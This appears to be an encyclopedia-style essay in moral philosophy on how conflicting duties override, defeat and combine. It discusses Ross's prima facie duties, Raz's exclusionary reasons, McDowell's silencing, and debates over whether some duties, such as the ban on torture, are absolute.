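# When moral duties conflict: overriding, weighing and combining moral considerations

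## What it means for a moral duty to be overridable

A moral duty is overridable if another moral consideration can make it right not to do what the duty requires. Most moral philosophers think many ordinary duties are overridable, including the duties to keep promises, tell the truth and return what one has borrowed. W. D. Ross (1930) gave the standard modern example in *The Right and the Good*. Someone has promised to meet a friend at a particular time for some trivial purpose, but by breaking the appointment he could prevent a serious accident or help the victims of one. Ross thought he should break it, and few readers have disagreed. It is harder to say what moral force, if any, the promise still has.

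A much older example appears near the start of Plato's *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's translation (1930). Socrates is testing the idea that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Suppose a man takes weapons from a friend who is in his right mind, and the friend then goes mad and demands them back. Socrates suggests that it would be unjust to return them, or to tell the friend nothing but the truth while he is in that state. Shorey notes that returning a deposit was the typical instance of just conduct in antiquity, when banks were rare, so the example involves one of the plainest duties Socrates's listeners knew. A little later, Socrates gets his companion to agree that the weapons are still "due to him in a sense". Plato uses the case to reject a definition of justice and doesn't explain what that sense is.

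### Duties that count without settling the matter

Ross explained this by saying that the promise gives rise to a prima facie duty, which many writers now call a pro tanto duty (Latin for "to that extent"). He defined a prima facie duty as a characteristic that an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as the keeping of a promise. An act with this characteristic would be one's duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Duty proper, or all-things-considered duty, is what one ought to do once everything morally relevant is taken into account. In the accident case there are two pro tanto duties, to keep the appointment and to relieve distress, and one all-things-considered duty, which is to help.

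Ross thought that each pro tanto duty rests on a definite kind of circumstance, and he listed seven types:

- fidelity, which covers promises and also truth-telling, since someone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes not to lie
- reparation for one's own earlier wrongs
- gratitude for what others have done for one
- justice, by which he meant bringing people's happiness into line with their merit
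- beneficence, or making others better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure
- self-improvement in virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

Ross kept the duty not to harm others apart from beneficence because it seemed to him more binding. We do not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. He later combined justice, self-improvement and beneficence into a single duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five duties. He did not claim that the list was complete. Many familiar duties combine several of those on it. The duty to obey the law, for instance, comes partly from gratitude for the benefits of living under it, partly from an implicit promise that permanent residents make, and, where the laws are beneficial, partly from the good they do.

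The name "prima facie duty" has caused much confusion, and Ross apologised for it when he introduced it. One fault is that it sounds like a kind of duty, but a pro tanto duty may turn out not to be what one ought to do at all. The worse fault is that "prima facie" means "at first sight", which suggests an appearance that a closer look might dispel. For example, a man may believe that he promised to come on Tuesday, then check his diary and find that he said Thursday. He only seemed to have a duty to come on Tuesday, so there is nothing to override. In the accident case, by contrast, he did make the promise, and a closer look would not remove the duty. Ross called what he had in mind "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation". Shelly Kagan (1989), in *The Limits of Morality*, preferred "pro tanto" for this reason and took it to be what Ross had meant.

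Ross pointed to what people feel and do afterwards as evidence that an overridden promise still counts. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help at an accident feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and recognises a duty to make it up to the friend somehow. The feeling alone is weak evidence, since people feel bad about many things that were never wrong. The duty to make it up to the friend is better evidence, since it is not obvious why the person would owe the friend anything if the promise had lapsed when the accident happened.

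Plato's case may be different. The friend may still have a claim to his weapons that the danger outweighs, or his madness may suspend the claim until he recovers. The weapons should not be returned in either case, so we cannot tell from that verdict which explanation is correct.

### One aspect of an act, and the whole of it

The definition rests on a distinction between two kinds of property. Any act falls under several descriptions. Stopping at the roadside tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and tends to be right because it relieves someone's distress. Ross called such a tendency "parti-resultant" because an act has it through one component of its nature. He called being one's actual duty "toti-resultant" because an act has that property through its whole nature.

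Ross compared moral tendencies to forces in physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but how it actually moves depends on all the forces acting on it. A table holding up a cup is not an exception to the law of gravity. In the same way, Ross thought, the principle that promise-breaking counts against an act can hold in every case, even when breaking the promise is right. He warned against pressing the comparison, because a force is a cause and a moral tendency is not. He thought the relation between an act's features and its rightness was more like the relation between the attributes of a geometrical figure. But an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area, whereas a description such as "keeping a promise" never guarantees that an act is right, since the act will also have other features, some of which may count against it. He suspected that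 almost every act is mixed in this way, because probably no act benefits someone without harming someone else. The right act is then the one available to the agent that has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

### The two theories Ross rejected

One of the two simpler theories Ross argued against was Kant's, which held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, may never be broken to relieve distress. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is. Ross replied that almost all other moralists, and most ordinary people, think it is sometimes right to lie or break a promise.

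A defender of strict rules can repair them by writing in exceptions, as in "never lie, except to save a friend's life." Mark Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, points out that these exceptions soon multiply, and that it becomes hard to say what they have in common beyond being needed to get the verdicts right. Schroeder (2020), in *The Fundamental Reason for Reasons Fundamentalism*, raises a more serious problem. If you have promised to be on time for a meeting and pass someone who has fallen and needs help getting up, you may be a little late, but you may not miss a wedding for the same reason. If there has been a mass shooting and you are the only emergency physician available, you may miss either. In general, a more important promise needs a better excuse, and the same is true of lies, unfair treatment and failures to help. This pattern is a coincidence if morality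 is a list of rules with built-in exceptions, but it is what we would expect if the promise and the emergency both count, and count to different degrees.

The other theory was the "ideal utilitarianism" of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, which holds that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible and counts more than pleasure as good. Moore and Rashdall would also stop at the accident, so that case does not distinguish their view from Ross's. Ross needed a case in which the amounts of good are nearly equal. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, that another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom one has promised nothing, and that the two acts are otherwise equal in their effects. If only the total matters, one must break the promise. Ross thought that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it.

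The utilitarian can answer that the other effects are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens people's confidence in one another and breaking them weakens it. If the gain in confidence is worth *x* and the loss *y*, keeping the promise yields 1,000 + *x* and breaking it yields 1,001 − *y*, and the first may well be larger. Ross replied by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. After the loss of confidence, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is more than 1,000 + *x* however small *z* is, so the utilitarian must again say that the promise should be broken. Ross also imagined two men dying together alone, one of whom has promised something to the other. The promise still seems to bind, although nobody's confidence in promises is at stake.

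The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) discusses in detail W. A. Pickard-Cambridge's essays of 1932, which present cases that seem to favour the utilitarian. In one, Chuck has promised to put a new string on Peter's violin by four o'clock tomorrow, but before he does, Peter falls ill and will never be able to play again. Chuck no longer seems to have any duty to replace the string, and the utilitarian can explain this by pointing out that no good would come of it. Ross answered in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939) that both men had understood the promise to lapse in such an event. But why would they understand it that way, if not because keeping it would then be pointless? A utilitarian can also count breaking a promise as bad in itself, which would account for much of what Ross said about the 1,001 units.

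If the utilitarian does take that line, the two sides are closer than they look, because both hold that the promise counts and that it can be outweighed. Schroeder says the difference is that one side sees competing reasons in the accident case and the other sees competing values. The two views have different implications in other cases, most clearly where someone could kill one innocent person to stop two other people from each committing a similar killing. If killings are simply bad outcomes, one is better than two, and a further argument is needed to explain why the agent should not kill.

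### From duties to reasons

Most recent work in this area discusses reasons where Ross discussed prima facie duties. A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that counts for or against an act, and one ought to do whatever the balance of all one's reasons supports. This is partly a change of label, and Ross himself wanted a separate noun to replace "duty" with an adjective attached. His colleague H. A. Prichard proposed "claim", but Ross rejected it, mainly because a claim seems to require two people and it would be artificial to say that one's own character has a claim on one to improve it, a problem that "reason" avoids.

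However, "reason" is a broader term than "duty". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives the example of someone with spare cash, who has a reason to spend it at a restaurant, because she would enjoy the meal, and a reason of gratitude to buy a present for a person who did her a good turn. Ross's list becomes the moral part of a longer list, and the resulting "ought" need not be a moral one. "Reason" is also a weaker term, since a duty puts someone under some pressure to act, while a reason may only count in favour of acting. This may be part of why not everyone accepts the translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Ross describes it as controversial to read his prima facie duties as moral reasons, and more controversial still to read them as reasons without qualification.

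Philosophers also dispute whether duty proper explains prima facie duty or the reverse. Ross's 1930 definition explains prima facie duty in terms of duty proper. By 1939 he seems to have reversed this, taking prima facie duty as basic, understood as an act's fitting one aspect of the situation, and explaining overall duty in terms of it. Many who write about reasons similarly hold that facts about what we ought to do rest on facts about reasons, and some hold that all normative facts do. John Broome, in *Reason Fundamentalism and What Is Wrong with It*, calls this last view a dogma and denies that reasons are the fundamental element. Jonathan Dancy, in *More Right than Wrong*, thinks that Ross never managed to relate the two notions, and would drop duty proper and speak only of what we have most duty to do. The question remains open, and *The Moral Philosophy of W. D. Ross* (2025), edited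 by Robert Audi and David Phillips, includes a chapter by Roger Crisp on what the distinction is and where it came from. The answer doesn't affect the accident case, since on either view the promise counts and the victims' need prevails.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), calling a pro tanto duty overridden means only that it fails to become one's actual duty because a conflicting duty, or several together, does. Suppose a man has a duty of fidelity to keep an appointment and a duty of beneficence to help someone, but he cannot do both. Considering both duties, he ought to help, so his duty to keep the appointment is overridden. This definition does not mention strength or weight, so it leaves open at least three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

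The accident case shows that the duty to keep a promise to meet a friend can be overridden, but it leaves open whether some duties, such as the duty not to torture, can never be. Someone could accept everything above about promises and still hold that no emergency would justify torture.

Saying that the victims' need outweighs the appointment may explain why the duty to help them prevails, or it may only restate that it does. Ross saw no general rules for comparing how stringent duties are. A philosopher could agree that every duty can be overridden and still deny that there is any scale on which the prevailing duty has more of something than the other.

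Suppose that the person by the road has only a sprained ankle, and that the traveller has promised to be at the meeting, owes his friend a large favour, and has wronged him in the past by failing to turn up. We might be confident that the duty to help would outweigh any one of these considerations and still not know whether it outweighs all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* separates the question of how the reasons for one option combine from the question of how the totals for rival options compete. Ross's phrase "the greatest balance" tends to blur the two questions. It seems to tell us to total each side and compare, but Ross gave no method for finding the totals.

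Philosophers also use the word "overriding" when discussing a different issue, whether morality takes precedence over self-interest. *Weighing Reasons* describes a choice between benefiting oneself and giving a smaller benefit to a stranger. Prudence might rule out helping the stranger while morality permits it. This is a conflict between the prudential and moral standpoints, and deciding which takes precedence doesn't settle what to do when keeping a promise conflicts with helping at an accident. The agent's own losses can still affect what morality requires. If saving a child from a burning building would mean severe burns, for example, it may be morally permissible to stay outside.

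## The different ways a duty can be defeated

Philosophers use "defeat" for anything that stops a duty from settling what one ought to do. The term leaves open whether the mad friend's claim to his weapons is outweighed or only suspended. Such differences are easier to see with an ordinary promise. *Against Second-Order Reasons* (Daniel Whiting, 2017) uses the example of Kelly, who has promised to meet Dave at the pub. Here are five things that might happen to her promise.

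### One promise, five defeats

One consideration outweighs another when it supports an incompatible act and counts for more. If Kelly passes a burning building with a child inside on her way to the pub, the child's need outweighs her promise to Dave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a case like this by giving the rescue 100 units and the promise 25, and both keep their full weight when they conflict. Kelly does the right thing by rescuing the child, but she leaves a real duty unmet, so she may owe Dave something afterwards.

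Now suppose there is no fire, but Dave got the promise out of Kelly by threatening her. Many philosophers think that such a promise gives her no reason to go. On this view, coercion is a disabler, a fact that stops something from counting as a reason when it otherwise would. It isn't itself a reason to stay away, so Kelly can still go to the pub if she wants to. But because she never had a duty to go, Dave has no complaint if she stays at home.

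Suppose instead that Kelly promised freely, and Dave rings at noon to say she needn't come. Whiting treats this as disabling too, since the promise no longer counts in favour of going. But Kelly was bound until noon, and if she also failed to turn up last week, Dave's call about tonight doesn't excuse that. Also, only Dave could release her, whereas a threat disables a promise without anyone deciding that it should. It is therefore useful to have a separate word and say that Dave cancels the duty.

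The promise may also survive with less weight. Perhaps Dave will be at the pub all evening with a dozen other people and will hardly notice whether Kelly comes. In Whiting's example, Dave has needlessly and knowingly insisted on a meeting place that is very inconvenient for her. Facts like these are modifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a modifier to a dimmer and a disabler to an on/off switch. Some modifiers strengthen a reason, as when Kelly is the only person around who can help someone. A modifier that weakens a duty does not defeat it by itself. If the promise would normally have a weight of 25 and Kelly's tiredness gives her a reason of weight 10 to stay at home, she should go. If Dave's indifference reduces the promise's weight to 5, her reason to stay at home outweighs it, although that reason is no stronger than before. Holists about reasons, who think the same fact can count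 differently in different circumstances, rely on disablers and modifiers, but they disagree about whether general moral principles are compatible with this variation.

The last kind of defeat involves an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose Kelly draws up the rota at a hospital and has undertaken to do it on clinical grounds alone. Tonight those grounds slightly favour putting herself on the shift, because she knows the patients a little better than her colleague does. Her promise to Dave that she would go to the pub would normally be enough to tip the decision the other way, but her undertaking bars her from acting on it. The undertaking itself does not count for or against her working tonight, and if the clinical grounds left her free, she could go to the pub as promised. The promise keeps its full weight, and Dave can reasonably expect an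 apology.

### Telling them apart

One test is to make the promise more important and see whether the verdict could change. A promise to be a witness at Dave's wedding would outweigh many small emergencies that justify missing a drink, though not a child's life. But a solemn oath extracted by threats is no more binding than a casual promise extracted by threats. Whiting's test is whether it would make sense for Kelly to regret not going, on the ground that she had promised.

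| What happens to the promise | Could a more important promise change the verdict? | Does regret about the promise make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency outweighs it | Yes, if it is important enough | Yes |
| Coercion disables it | No | No |
| Dave cancels it | No | No |
| Dave's indifference weakens it, and tiredness wins | Yes | Yes, but less |
| The rota undertaking excludes it | No, if the undertaking covers promises of that kind | Yes |

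The first test works only if it makes the promise itself more important. If Dave made threats and will lose his job unless Kelly appears, she may have some reason to go, but that reason is his need, not her promise.

Exclusion matches disabling on the first test and outweighing on the second, which is why its defenders think it is a separate kind of defeat. Whiting describes a further difference, which appears when the reasons for and against an act are exactly balanced. Adding a reason against the act or weakening a reason for it can tip the balance. Adding an exclusionary reason doesn't change the balance, because it affects only which reasons the person may act on.

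When it isn't clear how a duty has been defeated, it can help to imagine the case without the opposing consideration. Suppose that Plato's friend had left a cloak instead of weapons, and asks for it back on a cold night while he is still mad. It seems that one should return it. If so, madness alone does not disable his claim, and the danger must be what defeats it in the original case. The danger might outweigh the claim or make it lapse. If a claim to a deposit lapsed whenever returning it would be dangerous, the strength of the claim should make no difference, but it seems to make some. A slight risk that would justify keeping the friend's penknife might not justify keeping the tools he needs to earn his living. This suggests that the danger outweighs the claim, though someone who doesn't share these reactions will not be persuaded.

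### Raz's exclusionary reasons

Joseph Raz introduced exclusionary reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999, first published 1975). In one of his examples, a friend tells Ann late one evening about a complicated investment, and the offer lapses at midnight. After a long and upsetting day, Ann is too tired to trust her judgment of the investment, so she turns it down. According to Raz, her tiredness is a reason not to act on the investment's merits as she now sees them. It has no bearing on the merits themselves, and she doesn't think that the investment is bad or that the reasons against it are stronger than the reasons for it.

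A case from epistemology has the same structure. A pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach the destination, then notices that at this altitude there is a 50 per cent chance of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that causes mistakes in reasoning. If the calculations are correct, they are still good evidence about the fuel. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers think the risk of hypoxia excludes them as a basis for belief. It contrasts this case with that of someone who seems to see a pink elephant and then learns that the coffee contained a hallucinogen. Many epistemologists think the appearance then stops being evidence, which would make the drug a disabler.

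Raz was mainly interested in rules, orders, promises and decisions. He held that a rule combines a reason to do what it requires with an exclusionary reason not to follow some of the competing reasons. Ulrike Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, examines whether the same idea explains how moral duties differ from ordinary reasons. If it does, Kelly's promise to Dave is more than a reason to be weighed against others. It bars her from staying away to watch a film, however good, but not from staying away to save a child, because a promise to meet someone for a drink excludes only some kinds of competing reason.

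It is not obvious how a reason could defeat a weightier one without affecting its weight. Kenta Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, highlights an explanation of Raz's that even his supporters tend to overlook. An exclusionary reason is only a reason not to act *for* the excluded reason. One may still do what the excluded reason supports, as long as one does it for some other reason. One can therefore comply with both, and Raz thinks that one should, where possible, comply to some extent with all the reasons that apply. Suppose, in Whiting's adaptation of another of Raz's examples, that Kelly has promised Dave to choose their daughter's school on educational grounds, not for the sake of their careers. She can still choose the school that would help her career if she chooses it for its teaching. Raz's explanation is persuasive when the best school for the daughter is also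 the best for Kelly's career. When it isn't, Kelly cannot comply with both reasons, and those are the only cases in which the exclusion affects which school the daughter attends.

### Acting against the balance of reasons

Critics have focused on such cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman promises her partner that she will consider only what is best for their daughter, and not her own enjoyment of coffee, when deciding how to spend a bonus. The daughter is already very happy and the money will make little difference to her, so the balance of reasons strongly favours buying an espresso machine or giving the money to an effective charity. If the promise is an exclusionary reason, the mother may still be required to spend the money on her daughter. Raz considered it a merit of his theory that it allows this, but others, including Ruth Chang and Garrett Cullity, consider it a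 defect, since people usually suppose that one ought to do whatever the balance of reasons supports.

Whiting shows how sharply the two ideas conflict. Suppose educational considerations favour school A, but weightier career considerations favour school B. If Kelly ought to do what she has most reason to do, she ought to choose B. By the same principle, she ought to keep her promise to decide on educational grounds. Together these imply that she ought to choose B on educational grounds, which makes no sense because those grounds favour A. Whiting thinks this shows that anyone who believes in exclusionary reasons needs a different account of what one ought to do, though he doesn't present it as a refutation. Raz had such an account. He held that a person ought to act for an undefeated reason, and that a reason can be defeated by being excluded as well as by being outweighed.

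The critic can also explain the examples without exclusionary reasons. The promise about the bonus is itself a weighty reason against buying the machine, so perhaps the balance favoured the daughter all along. Ann's tiredness makes a costly mistake more likely, which is an ordinary reason not to commit her money tonight. Kenneth Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues more generally that deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons.

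The two explanations differ when the stakes are higher. If the bonus would save ten lives, surely the promise should give way. The critic says that the lives outweigh it. Raz's defender must say that the promise never excluded considerations of that kind, which is plausible enough, since no sensible partner would have meant it to. But if the reasons a promise excludes were always just those too light to outweigh it, the idea of exclusion would explain nothing that weight does not. The defender needs cases in which a heavy reason is excluded while a lighter one of a different kind is not. Kelly's rota may be such a case, since she is not allowed to give herself the evening off for a fairly important private engagement but is allowed to do so for a small clinical advantage. A critic will reply that the fairness of the rota and her colleagues' reliance on it are weighty reasons too.

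### Acting for a reason, for a reason

Whiting's own objection is that exclusionary reasons are impossible. He starts from the idea that reasons must be able to guide us, so if something is a reason for you to do a thing, you must be able to do it for that reason. An exclusionary reason is supposed to be a reason not to act for some other reason, so it must be possible to refrain from acting for one reason because of another. Whiting thinks this is impossible. Kelly can choose a school because of its teaching, and she can turn her attention to the teaching because she promised to. But turning her attention to something is a mental act, and the promise is an ordinary reason for it. He thinks the promise cannot be her reason for basing her choice on the teaching.

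Whiting supports this with an argument about credit. Someone who does the right thing for a good reason deserves credit for it. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to, and acts for that reason because somebody will reward her for acting creditably. She seems to deserve no credit. Whiting concludes that she is not acting on the promise, and that it is incoherent to describe her as acting for one reason on the basis of another.

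Sophie Keeling (2023), in *Controlling our Reasons*, replies that we can control the reasons for which we act. We tell people that they should volunteer to help others rather than to look good, and we don't accept the excuse that they can't control their motives. If we are right to hold people accountable for their reasons, and people are accountable only for what they can control, then they can control their reasons. Keeling concedes that they can't do so at will. If you offer someone twenty euros to bake bread for the reason that it would make you happy, they can bake the bread but can't simply choose to do it for that reason. But nobody can adopt a belief just because they are offered twenty euros either, and we still hold people responsible for their beliefs, because beliefs respond to evidence. Our motives can respond to reasons in a similar way. In Keeling's example, Julia volunteers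 to improve her CV. After reading some ethics, she decides that personal gain is a bad kind of reason for volunteering, and she carries on because it helps people.

Julia's change of motive is easy to recognise, and it seems to be more than a trick of attention. But Keeling calls her own account of the case tentative, and allows that the case may not involve exclusion. Julia may have concluded that improving her CV was never a good reason for volunteering, in which case her reading revealed a disabler. Keeling (2025) says in *Responding to Second-Order Reasons* that in exclusion, by contrast, the excluding reason must cause the other reason to have no effect, as a switch can block an electrical process. The person must also be disposed to see the blocked reason as the wrong kind of reason to act on, which is different from seeing it as no reason. For example, someone who has promised her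 therapist not to do things simply to please others might still think that pleasing them would be good.

Sekine's reply to the argument about credit is simpler. Suppose that Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to, and acts for that reason out of respect for the practice of promising. She now seems to deserve credit, though she is still acting for a reason for a reason. In the original example, she seemed to deserve none because of the reward. This seems right, and it removes Whiting's main support for the impossibility claim. It does not show that exclusion is possible, because Kelly acts *for* a reason in Sekine's example, and exclusion means *not* acting for one. Sekine leaves open how well his account fits exclusionary reasons.

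Sekine also discusses an experiment that Giuseppe Rocché took to suggest that people cannot exclude reasons in this way. Researchers gave judges a sexual assault case and asked whether they would convict. Some judges also received evidence about the alleged victim's sexual history and had to decide whether a statute made it inadmissible. The conviction rate was 49.1 per cent among judges who never saw the evidence, 7.7 per cent among those who admitted it, and 20 per cent among those who ruled it inadmissible. The last rate is far below what one would expect if all the judges in that group had disregarded the evidence. Sekine infers that excluding a reason is hard but that some judges can do it. Even this inference may be too strong, because the judges decided for themselves whether to admit the evidence, and those who ruled it out may have been readier to convict from the start.

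N. P. Adams (2021), in *In Defense of Exclusionary Reasons*, avoids the psychological question by dropping Raz's claim that exclusion concerns motives and basing exclusion on justification instead. On a view like this, the rota undertaking means that Kelly's promise to Dave cannot justify giving herself the evening off, whatever her motives. Whiting's objection then no longer applies, but the worry about acting against the balance of reasons remains.

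### Silencing

John McDowell thinks that a requirement of virtue goes further and silences the considerations opposed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Victoria, who would enjoy a third donut but would be gluttonous to eat it. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a virtuous person's desires are in harmony with her judgment, so if Victoria is virtuous, she is not tempted. McDowell argues that she would be tempted if her enjoyment were a reason to eat the donut, so in these circumstances it is no reason at all.

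Silencing removes a reason as completely as disabling does, but the cause is different. A threat disables Kelly's promise whether or not she has anything better to do. A silenced reason stops counting only because a requirement opposes it, and it would count again if the requirement went away.

This leads to trouble when the reasons for a requirement only narrowly outweigh the reasons against it. Suppose that the reasons to refuse the donut weigh 51 and the reasons to eat it weigh 50. Victoria is then required to refuse, and if the requirement silences the opposing reasons, their weight falls from 50 to 0. If the donut were slightly more delicious, so that the reasons to eat it would weigh 52, she would no longer be required to refuse and nothing would silence those reasons. A tiny improvement in the donut would therefore raise their weight from 0 to 52. It is also hard to see why the reasons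 to refuse had to outweigh the reasons to eat the donut if those reasons turn out to have no weight.

A defender of silencing can answer that requirements of virtue do not come from weighing, so they never win narrowly. That avoids the jump, but it doesn't fit the accident case, where the verdict seems to depend on how much is at stake on each side. Others have criticised silencing as a godlike ideal, unsuitable for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Jeffrey Seidman accepts it only in a narrow range of cases, while Denise Vigani defends it using empirical work on how people construe their situations. Silencing may not be needed to explain some of the cases where it sounds most natural. A bully's pleasure in humiliating someone seems to count for nothing, but plausibly that is because it is pleasure in humiliation, so it would count for nothing even if no requirement defeated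 it.

The weakest step in McDowell's argument is the inference that if there is a reason to do something, a virtuous person will be tempted to do it. Someone who stops to help at an accident may feel no pull towards the appointment with a friend that she is missing. It would be strange if she didn't have to make it up to her friend just because she was too virtuous to feel tempted.

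## Whether some duties can never be overridden

Ross's accident case shows that something more important can override a promise to meet a friend. Some philosophers think that a few duties are absolute, meaning that no other consideration could override them. They think, for example, that nothing could make it right to torture a child or to execute someone for a crime he did not commit.

### Three claims about absoluteness

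People who call a duty absolute may mean that a principle has no exceptions, so that any act fitting a certain description, such as "punishing someone known to be innocent", is wrong.

They may instead mean that the duty has lexical priority, so that no amount of some lower consideration outweighs it. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives as examples absolutist ethics and Cardinal Newman's view that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Lexical priority is always over something in particular. According to Benedict Rumbold (2019), almost all writers on rights agree that there are some considerations to which rights never yield. One can think that no amount of mild amusement could justify killing someone and still think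 that saving enough lives could.

People who say a duty can never be overridden may mean that nobody should weigh it against anything. On this view, a decent person doesn't treat torturing a child as an option, so she doesn't compare its benefits with the reasons against it. This is close to Raz's idea of exclusion and McDowell's idea of silencing.

Giving a goal lexical priority differs from holding a principle without exceptions. Consider again the person who could kill one innocent person to stop two others from each committing a similar killing. If preventing killings has lexical priority over every other goal, he should kill, since one killing is better than two. An exceptionless principle against killing the innocent forbids him to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes this prohibition as typical of the most familiar deontological theories,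 on which each person must obey certain norms rather than maximise obedience to them. Someone can also reject weighing without claiming that right and wrong apply everywhere. In 1978 Charles Fried held that right and wrong are not matters of degree, but that in a catastrophe the usual categories of judgment no longer apply. He later wrote, in *Heaven*, that he had been wrong, and argued that torture is morally a clearer case than killing.

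### Exceptions written into the description

We can easily make a duty absolute by definition. If "murder" means wrongful killing, murder is always wrong, and even someone who thinks that killing is often right can agree. Aristotle noticed that words such as "murder", "theft" and "adultery" already imply that the act is bad. A rule against murder in this sense doesn't help an officer decide whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because to apply the rule he must first decide whether the killing would be wrong.

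Some exceptions seem legitimate, though. In *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976), Judith Jarvis Thomson asks how a victim may use an anti-tank gun on an attacker if everyone has a right not to be killed. One reply she considers is that the attacker has forfeited the right. If we write this exception into the duty, it becomes a duty not to kill the innocent, which still rules out a great deal.

Alan Gewirth discusses rights that impose duties on other people, so an absolute right corresponds to an absolute duty. His *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981, reprinted in Carlos Nino's *Rights*, 1992) proposes three conditions for acceptable exceptions. First, the right must be described in a way that ordinary practical thinking can recognise, which excludes rights overloaded with exceptions. Second, a valid moral principle must justify the restriction, so a right may be limited to the innocent but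 not to members of one race. Third, the description must not mention the disastrous consequences of respecting the right. The teaching notes in Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) express some doubt about exactly what rule separates good exceptions from bad ones, but the purpose of the third condition is clear enough. It excludes a right not to be tortured "unless torture is necessary to save a city", which could never conflict with saving a city. Huemer similarly allows absolutists to define a kind of act by its motives or circumstances, but not by the value of its consequences.

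A duty is absolute in a non-trivial sense if every act it forbids is wrong whatever else is true, if we can tell which acts it covers without first knowing which acts are right, and if its description doesn't mention how much good or harm depends on obeying it. "Never punish someone you know to be innocent" could be such a duty, but "Never kill unjustly" could not, because we can't tell which killings are unjust without first knowing which are wrong.

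The dispute concerns rules that are more specific than a general moral principle but broader than a judgment about one occasion, such as a rule against killing innocent people. The principle of utility might seem to be absolute, since a utilitarian allows no exceptions to it. Gewirth called this Principle Absolutism and set it aside, because a principle so general leaves open whether any specific right is absolute. He also set aside the claim that one person's right is absolute on a particular occasion, once we have dealt with every ground for overriding it.

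### Anscombe on injustice

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that the justice of many acts depends on the circumstances, including their expected consequences. Blowing up a man's machine without his consent is normally unjust, but it may not be if the explosion would divert a flood. But she thought that punishing a man in court for something he clearly did not do was as plain a case of injustice as there could be, so no consequences could make it just. Since a just person does not act unjustly, a just person will never do this, whatever is at stake. Anscombe said that she did not want to argue with anyone who thought in advance that the question was open, because he "shows a corrupt mind".

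A follower of Ross can accept that the punishment would be unjust even if it saved a city, but will deny that injustice always settles what one ought to do. Anscombe argued that asking whether one "morally ought" to commit an injustice made sense only against the background of a divine law, which most of her opponents did not believe in. If she is right, the follower of Ross must explain what he is asking beyond whether the act is unjust. But a judge who knows that the city will burn has to decide what to do, whether or not he uses the word "ought", and it is not obvious that the injustice of one option must settle the matter. Anscombe thought that philosophers still lacked the account of human nature and flourishing needed to show why a person must be just.

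### Nagel and Nozick on the limits of what we may do to people

Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972) tries to explain why the gains to other people might be irrelevant. Nagel held that hostile treatment is a relation between persons, and that something about the person we attack must make the treatment appropriate. Shooting back at a soldier who is shooting at us responds to the threat he poses, but bombing a city's inhabitants to make their government surrender is not a response to anything about them. The good it does others cannot justify it, because that good is not a fact about the victims.

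Nagel illustrated this by asking what we could say to the person we harm. Someone who leaves one passenger on a sinking ship to save several others could explain the choice to the passenger left behind. Nagel thought a torturer could not sincerely offer a similar explanation to a prisoner while pulling out the prisoner's fingernails to get the names of his confederates, though the torturer could offer it to the rest of the world.

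This explains why an injury to an innocent person is more than a harm to be weighed against benefits. It less clearly supports a ban on torture, since a prisoner who has planted a bomb is himself a threat. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* describes Uwe Steinhoff's view that torture can be justified in certain narrow cases of self-defence, for reasons that do not depend on adding up consequences. Nagel tried to rule this out with a second restriction, that an attack must be aimed at what makes its target dangerous and not at his ordinary human vulnerability. Even then, one can ask why the victim must be able to accept the justification when thousands of lives are at stake. Nagel did not claim to have settled this, and he allowed that the consequences of obeying the prohibition might become so terrible that a person could not avoid guilt whatever he did.

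Robert Nozick, who is often listed as an absolutist, was also non-committal. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated rights as side constraints, which are limits on how we may pursue our goals rather than goals to promote. Huemer writes that Nozick appears to have held that violating these rights is always wrong. H. L. A. Hart, in a 1979 essay in Nino's anthology, called the rights "near absolute" and noted a possible exception for catastrophe. Hart's description is more accurate, since Nozick asks in a footnote whether one may violate a side constraint to avoid "catastrophic moral horror" and says that the question "is one I hope largely to avoid".

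### Gewirth's case of the son and his mother

Gewirth argued that a mother's right not to be tortured to death by her son is absolute. In his example, terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a distant city unless a young lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. In Gewirth's view, Abrams must refuse because his mother has this right.

The usual argument against absolute rights is that respecting a right may lead to a disaster, and since such a disaster ought never to happen, the right must give way. Gewirth pointed out that the same reasoning can be used to defend an absolute right. If Abrams tortures his mother to death, that is an unspeakable evil that ought never to happen, so he must respect her right not to be tortured to death. Each argument assumes that avoiding one of the two evils matters more, so neither should persuade someone who disagrees.

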